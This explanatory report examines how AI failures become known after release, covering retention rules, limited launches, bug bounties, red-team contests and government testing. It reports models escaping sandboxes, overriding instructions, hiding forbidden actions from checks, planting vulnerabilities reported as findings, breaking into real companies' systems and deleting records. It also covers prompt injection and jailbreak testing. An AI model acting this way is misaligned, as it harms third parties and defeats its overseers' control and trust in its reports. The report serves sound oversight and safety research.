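Keeping no records removes the risk that they will be stolen. A provider that stores a month of traffic from banks, hospitals and law firms holds a collection that a foreign intelligence service would value more than any one customer's files, so a retention rule meant to stop hackers also gives them a target. A court can also order the provider to hand over the records. Most of the people described in them, such as a patient whose doctor asked for help with a diagnosis, never agreed to have their information stored or disclosed. False alarms about misuse would fall mainly on people whose honest work resembles it, such as security teams and vaccine researchers, and their work is among the most sensitive. A provider that promises its staff will not read the text can change that policy next year, so customers need to trust it less if it keeps no copy.

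The victims of an attack, such as a hospital whose patient records are stolen, have no say in whether the hacker's AI provider keeps logs. A model that can work alone for hours can carry out much more of an attack than a chatbot could, so missing a pattern of misuse does more damage than it once did. Zero data retention (ZDR) also covers whoever is using the account, so a thief with a stolen key gets the privacy that the customer negotiated. Anthropic's original rule set retention at 30 days in most cases, with no human access by default. Supporters could fairly call this a small loss of privacy in exchange for being able to investigate. Stored records can also clear a customer whom a classifier has wrongly flagged.

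Both companies now accept that monitoring has to compare multiple requests, and that the customer can store the text while this happens. This answers much of the privacy objection while keeping automated detection. It is less clear that a customer's staff can replace the provider's investigators. A bank's security team knows which employees are allowed to test its defenses, but a provider's investigator may recognize a technique from an attack on another company. If a thief used keys from several companies, each company would have stored only part of the pattern.

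Outsiders also have few ways to check how well either system works. CBINEWS quoted Gogia as saying that the architecture was entirely feasible and that verification was the hard part. A customer can confirm that the records are in its own storage but can't easily find out how many attacks the provider's software missed, and the public knows even less. Finding out would require someone to test the software with planted attacks and publish the results.

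Retention rules can also change which failures occur. When Microsoft kept its employees off Fable 5, it removed a large group of expert users who might have found faults in the model, and they continued to expose faults in older models instead. A privacy design that regulated companies can accept should bring more of these companies to the newest models, creating both more failures there and more chances to notice them.

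### How enterprise failures reach the public

Failures in AI products sold to businesses become public mainly when someone outside the contract can examine the product or its output. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft sells to businesses for working with their email and documents. An attacker could have used an email to make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim Security had reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

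EchoLeak became public without any customer having to break a confidentiality agreement. A security company can study a product it doesn't depend on, and publishing a serious flaw brings it attention and business. But EchoLeak demonstrated what an attacker could do, and the public has only Microsoft's word that nobody did it. Outside researchers can also find only flaws they can reproduce. They could not have discovered, for example, that one company's assistant was quoting prices from an old contract, because the fault would exist only in that company's files.

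Mistakes in legal work surface because an opponent has a reason to look for them. When a lawyer files a brief that cites cases a model invented, opposing counsel looks them up and can't find them, and the judge may describe the error in a public decision. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such decisions from many countries, which had more than 500 entries by November 2025.

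The number of filings with invented citations must be higher than the database's count, since some opponents don't check citations and some judges don't write about what they find. The database is also a poor measure of failures in the enterprise channel. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, probably with the help of a consumer chatbot, and decisions often don't name the product. The total can grow because more people use AI or because judges have become more suspicious.

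Still, an invented citation in a court filing is unusually easy to catch because the filing is public and the citation can be readily checked. If the same lawyer asked the same model for a private memo on whether a client should settle, an invented case in that memo could harm the client just as much, but no opponent would read it.

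## Launches limited to researchers, partners or staff

Outsiders cannot examine a model that its provider has shown only to chosen researchers, partners or employees. This excludes security companies, which can buy a business product and attack it, and opposing lawyers, who can check the citations in a brief. The provider can watch the few known users closely, and if the model runs on the provider's own servers, it can cut off access at once. The users are often experts who will recognize a fault, and most of them want to help.

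A launch limited to a small group produces few sessions. If 200 people each run 20 sessions a day, a failure that occurs once in a million sessions will happen only about once every eight months. The users are also too alike. Vetted users seldom attack the model, and people who agreed to use it for one kind of work will never put it in many of the situations that ordinary customers would.

### GPT-2, DALL·E 2 and LLaMA

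When OpenAI held back the larger sizes of GPT-2 in 2019, it shared them with four research organizations. Each signed a non-commercial agreement, got a secure interface for generating text, or both. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that researchers at one of them, Cornell University, tested whether readers would believe fake news written by GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked articles from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the previous increase in size.

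The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the copies quickly learned to produce text consistent with each ideology. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further.

OpenAI took these studies into account when it released the largest size that November. They showed what a malicious person could do with the model, but not how often anyone was doing it. To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored public websites and forums, where it found talk of misuse and a few explicit plans but no direct misuse. It acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be hard to observe this way. Withholding the larger sizes also did not fully restrict access, since students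 at two universities replicated GPT-2 on their own and one group published its version.

OpenAI published something close to a failure rate for its image generator DALL·E 2, which it opened as a research preview in April 2022. The next month the preview had users in the low thousands, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, and OpenAI hoped to add 1,000 a week. Users had by then made more than 3 million images. OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations of its content policy. Confirmed violations were therefore fewer than about 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared.

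That rate leaves out violations that OpenAI's systems missed, as well as pictures that a user made and then abandoned. It also leaves out the model's own faults, because it covers only misuse. Early users exposed some of those faults during the preview by flagging biased and sensitive images. OpenAI used their reports to develop and evaluate a change that made pictures of people more diverse when the request didn't specify race or gender.

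Preview users also had a good reason to follow the rules, since a confirmed violation meant losing an account that many other people wanted. By September anyone could sign up, and 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI (2022). They made as many images in a day and a half as preview users had made in about the first month. The published rate would be a poor forecast for this larger group, which didn't have to wait for an invitation and probably included more people trying to make forbidden images.

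In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted the weights online, and within weeks hobbyists were running the model on laptops. The leak gave many more people a chance to find LLaMA's faults, but Meta could not withdraw the copies or see what people did with them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

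The members of Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud services and did not receive the weights, so Anthropic could withdraw a model released this way. In June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on the successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew it from customers. It later restored access for a set of US organizations.

The terms limited Mythos Preview to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) expected members to search their software for security holes, protect their devices, and test their systems by trying to break into them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost was unlikely to keep members from using the model heavily. The 150 or so organizations it added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. This made the membership more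 varied, but members still used the model for security work. A healthcare company, for example, used it to secure software, which would reveal little about how the model talks to patients.

A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos on launch day through a contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. On April 23, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access and had used the model continuously since launch day, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. If Bloomberg was right, two weeks of monitoring had failed to keep the group out, and the public learned about it from journalists.

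### What Anthropic's staff found first

Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced Glasswing. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that before letting staff use it in their coding tools, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments, a step the company had never taken before. The teams found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's, and an early version went into wide internal use on February 24.

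A few dozen significant incidents followed. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down all the similar evaluations other employees were running. It published an internal user's code on a public website against that person's wishes. In a test that asked it to escape from a closed computer and notify a researcher, the model succeeded, then posted details of its escape on public websites without being asked. In rare cases, it took actions it appeared to recognize as forbidden and tried to conceal them.

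The 24-hour review had caught none of the most worrying behavior. Anthropic's automated tester could not easily imitate very long sessions, and many of the worst actions were too rare to find without running a great many sessions. The company also acknowledged that keeping the model within a small group conflicted with exposing it to the variety of tasks it would meet in wider use. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, a problem that real work largely avoids. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering this possibility in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests.

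Automated monitoring of staff use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Nearly all the significant incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the model's training in response and found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

### What the partners could and could not add

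Outside organizations that tried the model in small pilots reported no serious incidents of reckless action. Some of them had used earlier versions, so better training cannot fully explain the lack of reports. The pilots may have been too small to show behavior this rare. Anthropic had also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse. This advice was sensible, but it kept the model out of some of the situations most likely to reveal the problem.

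The partners' published results are mostly about faults in other software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 announced that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security holes, and it did not discuss misbehavior by the model. It does give some evidence of the model's accuracy, from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. Reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, checked 1,752 reported holes that the model had rated as high or critical severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model had raised a false alarm in about 9% of cases and exaggerated the severity in another 28%.

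Expert partners are very good at catching this sort of mistake because they check each finding before fixing anything. They would also be well placed to catch a stranger failure that the system card describes. Earlier versions of the model, when asked to look for security holes, occasionally inserted one into the software and reported it as a finding. Anthropic saw this only in closed test environments.

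The same partners could reveal very little about whether Mythos Preview flatters lonely people, encourages delusions or gives bad medical advice, because security engineers rarely have such conversations with it. Anthropic tested the model's answers about suicide, eating disorders and politics, but put the results in an appendix because they mattered less for such a small release. The program was just as unlikely to reveal everyday fraud or propaganda, because Anthropic had chosen members with reputations to protect. Anthropic also planned to base its bug bounty and threat intelligence on generally available models, so neither would provide much direct evidence about Mythos Preview.

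A limited launch could be designed to study consumer harm. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, recommends real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, rolled out gradually, as clinical trials are. Such a trial would need a very different group of users from Glasswing's. It would have to admit ordinary people, including some who are vulnerable, and follow them for months.

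In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some of them. Of the 530 serious security holes it had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, only 75 had a fix, and describing the others would have helped attackers. But Anthropic could have published how often partners saw the model ignore an instruction or exceed its permissions, because that would not have revealed any security holes.

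### GPT-5.6's two-week preview

OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to do this before a release. OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners in late June and said it would continue testing during the preview. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the group at around 20 government-approved organizations. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that by July 8 the White House had cleared the model and OpenAI was preparing to release it the next day.

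A preview of this size provides weak evidence about rare failures. If the correlation between sessions at the same partner is 0.05, sessions at 20 partners provide at most as much information as 400 independent sessions. By the rule of three, a preview with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 0.75%. The government was concerned about security, so there was also little reason to expect the approved organizations to use the model in ways that exposed other problems.

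### When only staff use the model

Internal use is the narrowest kind of limited launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious failures that had occurred before any public launch, OpenAI in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* and Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

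| Failure | Who noticed | Delay before the public heard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model got around restrictions to finish its tasks | OpenAI, while monitoring staff use | At least several weeks | Paused access, added tests and monitoring, then restored limited access |
| Three Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security tests | Anthropic, in a review of old logs | Up to 4 months | Stopped the tests, contacted the organizations, and added stronger isolation and live monitoring |
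| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same in January | Anthropic, while gathering files for an outside investigator | 7 to 8 months | Searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases |

OpenAI had built its model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal channel. But the rules of the public contest it was working on called for a public entry, and the model spent an hour getting past a restriction to submit one. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems, and hid part of what it was doing from an automated check.

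OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. The company used the incidents to write new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

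Outsiders had seen one of these failures without recognizing it. The contest entry contained a better way to train a small language model, and several contestants used it in their own entries even though OpenAI had quickly withdrawn the original. They could see that the method worked, but nothing in the entry suggested that OpenAI had told the model not to post it there.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

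Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises where a model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

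Anthropic began to look for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started its review two days later and identified all three incidents the next day. Some of the evidence had been in its logs for at least three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

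The two victims that Anthropic could reach by July 30 had not noticed anything. The repository's security system had removed the malicious program automatically, apparently without anyone tracing it to an AI company. These failures were well recorded, but nobody recognized them until a competitor's disclosure prompted a search.

The July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate was this low mainly because models rarely faced the situation that led to the failure. When Anthropic later simulated the situation that Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its bounds.

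The incidents are also a poor guide to ordinary use. The models had been told to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards used in its public products to measure what the models could do. It believes such behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

### How much outsiders can check

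Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model support the argument for starting small. In both cases, people doing real work exposed failures that planned tests had missed, and the company could change the model before more people used it. But these accounts come from the companies, which can describe only the failures they noticed. A small group is also not always closely watched. During Anthropic's security tests, break-ins went unnoticed for months, even though Anthropic knew exactly who was running the tests and stored the transcripts.

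A company's first explanation can also be too generous. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it was arguably reasonable for the models to have believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward carrying on. In July, it had also called the research model's decision to stop an encouraging sign. When it later reran the model from points in the same session, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the decision to stop may have been luck. In September, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in July.

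Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but for more than a month readers had only the milder version. Few could have challenged it, because Anthropic held most of the evidence. Outsiders can question a company's reasoning from its published documents. A post on Redwood Research's blog, for example, examined Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected a Mythos Preview pursuing its own goals. But outsiders need the transcripts to find a fact the documents omit, such as a deleted record.

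Anthropic has since released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate all four cases. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. It initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

Outsiders who run their own tests depend even less on the company's account. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publicly reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had the records, and its job was to look for dangerous behavior. A company in Project Glasswing might see the same behavior, but it joined to secure its software and has little to gain from publicizing the model's faults.

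## Bug bounties and outside red teams

Providers can pay outsiders to look for a model's faults. A bug bounty rewards people who report failures within its published scope. Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, can also be a contest with prizes or a government test. These arrangements bring in skilled people whom a launch channel might never attract, such as a security researcher with no use for a business assistant. But paid testers mostly look for the failures that earn them money, and the provider often decides whether anyone else learns what they found.

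### How the rules limit what testers find

Suppose hidden instructions on a web page cause a shopping agent to send its user's home address to a stranger. OpenAI (2026) would accept a report of this under the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March, if the attack works at least half the time. If the agent instead ordered 500 lamps because it misunderstood the user, OpenAI might pay for a report that showed plausible and material harm. It would probably pay nothing for a report that a chatbot gave the same user mistaken advice about a medicine.

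The 50% rule has a practical purpose, since engineers struggle to fix a fault they can't reproduce, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 5% of the time falls far short of the threshold, yet a criminal who got 10,000 agents to read it could expect 500 victims.

The table compares eight programs at four companies. Google's rules date from October 2025 and Microsoft's top reward from February 2025.

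| Program | Who may take part | What qualifies | Model behavior or software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Public | Security holes in products such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API; up to $172,000 with bonuses | Software only |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Public | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account bans | Behavior, mainly of agents; jailbreaks excluded |
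| OpenAI biology bounty | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's biology safeguards; up to $50,000 | Behavior, one kind only |
| Anthropic security bounty | Public | Security holes in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Software only |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats; up to $35,000 | Behavior, one kind only |
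| Anthropic's Fable 5 program | Security researchers | Jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking | Behavior, one kind only |
| Google AI bounty | Public | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model's parameters; up to $20,000 | Security effects only; jailbreaks and alignment problems excluded |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Public | Security holes and manipulation of the model; up to $30,000 | Behavior only if it threatens security |

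The biggest rewards are for conventional security holes. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's base payments for exceptional findings go up to $100,000, twice what the company offers for a universal biology jailbreak (OpenAI, 2026). No company in the table lists rewards for plain factual errors. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty and asks people to report them by email instead. Microsoft's bounty for its workplace Copilot typically pays nothing for inaccurate content, although a wrong figure may be the most expensive mistake such an assistant makes.

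Google has explained why it leaves these problems out. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct people to the feedback button inside each product because it records the model version and user context that Google's safety teams need to diagnose a fault and retrain the model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward program is the wrong format for problems with content. Google has a point, since engineers can fix a website vulnerability with one patch but usually can't correct a model's bad behavior that way. However, Google doesn't pay for reports sent through the feedback button, and someone who has never used the product, such as the subject of a fake picture, can't report a problem that way.

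Reports can also get lost between an operator and a provider. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so someone who gets Copilot to misbehave must work out which company is responsible. If the cause is a jailbreak of OpenAI's model, OpenAI's public safety bounty won't pay for it either.

Bounty rules also affect how hard people look for flaws just after a launch. Anthropic treats reports about previews and betas as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably lowers the reward. OpenAI plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features, so its newest products should attract more attention from bounty hunters.

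### Who hears about a finding

A successful bounty report always reaches the provider but may go no further. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that the program exists and that they took part, but need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. As with abuse reports, secrecy is easier to justify for details than for totals, such as the number of jailbreaks that testers found and the company fixed.

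Payment totals can't replace such a count. Anthropic rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, so a fault that 500 people noticed may produce one payment. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that one invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, one event accounts for most of it, and the total mainly shows where Google concentrated its effort.

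### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI filters that check questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic tested them with an invited group in 2024 and then with the public in February 2025. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic offered the invited group early access and up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results of the public demo, which had eight levels.

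| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Effort | An estimated 3,000 hours or more | More than 300,000 chats |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one that was borderline |
| Other results | | Two teams passed all eight levels with several separate jailbreaks |

Anthropic changed the system between the tests, so the results don't show that the public found what a selected group had missed. The 2024 prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a version that refused fewer of them. That version may have been easier to break. The tests also used different questions and rewards, and the participants' effort can't be compared directly because one test measured it in hours and the other in chats.

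Chance alone could explain the difference. If each participant in both tests had the same 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, 183 people would find none 58% of the time, or 34% if the borderline case counts as a success. For a clean comparison, Anthropic would have to give an invited group and an open one the same system, questions, time and rewards. It has instead kept improving the system, which is sensible for security. It opened another bounty in 2025, but on a different version of the classifiers, so the results don't help compare testers.

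### A public contest on AI agents

In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest, which Zou, Lin and colleagues described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Contestants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, each giving the agent tools to use and rules to follow. An attack succeeded if the agent broke a rule, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

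That is a success rate of about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had that chance, a persistent attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because people repeat what works and give up on what doesn't. Still, when the researchers tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

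The contest's organizers could calculate a rate because they recorded failed attempts, which bounty hunters rarely report, as well as successful ones. But the people making those attempts were trying to cause a failure, so the rate is little help in estimating how often an agent breaks its rules in ordinary office work. The organizers had also written the rules beforehand, so they would not have counted a foolish action that the rules permitted.

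Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offers $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A count of successful attacks gives a rude remark the same weight as a working cyberweapon. A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed why providers and governments might want a common way to distinguish minor failures from serious ones. Within days of the model's launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government's response led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks.

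Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 it announced a program on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where security researchers can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also creating a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock.

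With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic is drafting a scale that would judge each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
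| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

In its draft, Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise a level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it.

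The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, its behavior would have been rated severe. Today the same behavior would be rated level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating this way makes sense for deciding which report to handle first, but a lower level doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer, since other tools may have caught up.

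The discoverability score depends partly on whether the finder makes the jailbreak public. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on this criterion, while one that is already public gets the full score. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak therefore raises its severity rating. The higher rating accurately reflects the immediate danger, but a company could use it to pressure researchers not to publish.

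Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because its scale would probably have put Amazon's finding near the bottom. Competitors and Amazon itself are involved, which provides some protection against a scale designed to excuse one company. But the scale covers only hacking, so it leaves out cases where a model deletes a database without anyone jailbreaking it.

### Government tests before release

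Government testers don't depend on a bounty, and some can examine a model before its public release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and providers have voluntarily given both organizations early access.

The two governments published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 the next month. Both reports covered what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development. The Claude report also covered safeguards, which the US testers got past in most cases. The reports described the kinds of tests the governments had run and compared the models with earlier ones.

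Later findings have often come out through the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. The staff had tested it both before and after release. An attack that combined the holes could take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That December, the UK institute published some of its own results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Finding one took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The report didn't name the two models, so readers couldn't tell whose safeguards had improved.

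CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong." An outsider can't tell how much weight to give that judgment without knowing how many people tried to break the safeguards, or for how long. The UK institute gave the public more information in August, when it announced that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of its tests.

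Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication. None of these promises commits Anthropic or the government to publish the test results. Governments also have good reasons to concentrate on hacking and biological weapons, where they have expertise and secret information that companies lack. They have less of an advantage in judging whether a chatbot is too agreeable.

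### Legal protection and shared reports

Researchers who study such questions without an invitation risk losing their accounts, because many providers' terms forbid users to seek harmful output, which a safety researcher may need to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the risk of a ban or a lawsuit discourages useful work. They considered official access programs a poor substitute for independent access because the company chooses who gets in and may favor people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

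Researchers asked providers for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a provider could let universities and other trusted bodies vouch for applicants. It could also offer a fair appeal to anyone it had banned.

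Under its security bounty program, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its policy in good faith, but it alone decides whether they did. The program excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, so a researcher studying how Claude talks to suicidal users would have little reason to feel protected by the promise.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, to help providers reproduce them and judge their urgency. It also called for disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and for a shared system to send each report to every company the flaw might affect. The Gray Swan contest supports the case for a shared system, because attacks that worked on one company's model often worked on another's. Anthropic lets people who find software flaws report similar ones to other companies,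 but its model safety bounty forbids participants to share a jailbreak without consent, which makes it harder to report a jailbreak to every company it affects.

Providers have reasonable objections. Their filters can't detect a user's motives, so an exemption for research could shelter attackers, and a shared collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for theft. Broad programs might also attract more reports than anyone can read. Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that the software platform GitHub had split its bounty into public and private schemes. Anthropic already reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. These are good arguments for checking identities, requiring evidence and delaying publication, but they don't justify banning a researcher who met all those conditions or keeping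 a fault secret for years after its repair.

### What paid testers rarely look for

Bug bounties give testers little reason to look for harm that develops over months. Suppose a chatbot begins to support a user's delusion only after 200 hours of conversation. A tester who wanted to repeat the result ten times would need 2,000 hours and would have to imitate a vulnerable person convincingly throughout. Finding a security hole in a login page is quicker and pays better. Testers also can't ethically make someone ill to prove that the fault is real.

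Ordinary users can provide earlier warnings. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Descriptions of using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and someone watching the forum could have noticed the change almost as it happened. The posts couldn't show how common such use was or whether it was harmful, but they pointed to a use that OpenAI later admitted had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

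Bounty hunters also have little incentive to pursue faults that users like, because a flattering answer breaks no obvious rule. A single flattering answer looks like politeness, and the problem appears only across many conversations. OpenAI's safety bounty may consider unlisted flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, but excessive agreeableness rarely meets either condition. Dai and colleagues point out that bounties usually resolve one report at a time and that red teams recruit from predefined groups. They propose that anyone affected by a system should be able to report a bad experience, and that whoever collects the reports should look for patterns and act on them. People who are happy with bad advice would still not report it, though their relatives could.

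Outside testers also can't catch errors that appear only in an organization's own data, such as prices quoted from an old contract. Bounty rules rightly forbid them to look at such data, and under Anthropic's policy, researchers must avoid other people's data and communications. The customer has to find these errors itself. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' reports about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. A clinician who corrects one dose may assume the error was isolated, but many corrections together could show that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its staff and tell the tool's maker, but other hospitals that use the tool will learn of the problem only if the hospital or the maker passes the warning on.

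## Incident databases and reporting laws

Hospitals could learn of another hospital's warning through a public database, but only after someone had published it. The four best-known databases of AI failures all rely on already public material, mostly news. Reporting laws require some providers to report serious failures directly to the authorities, whether or not the press has covered them.

### How an event enters a database

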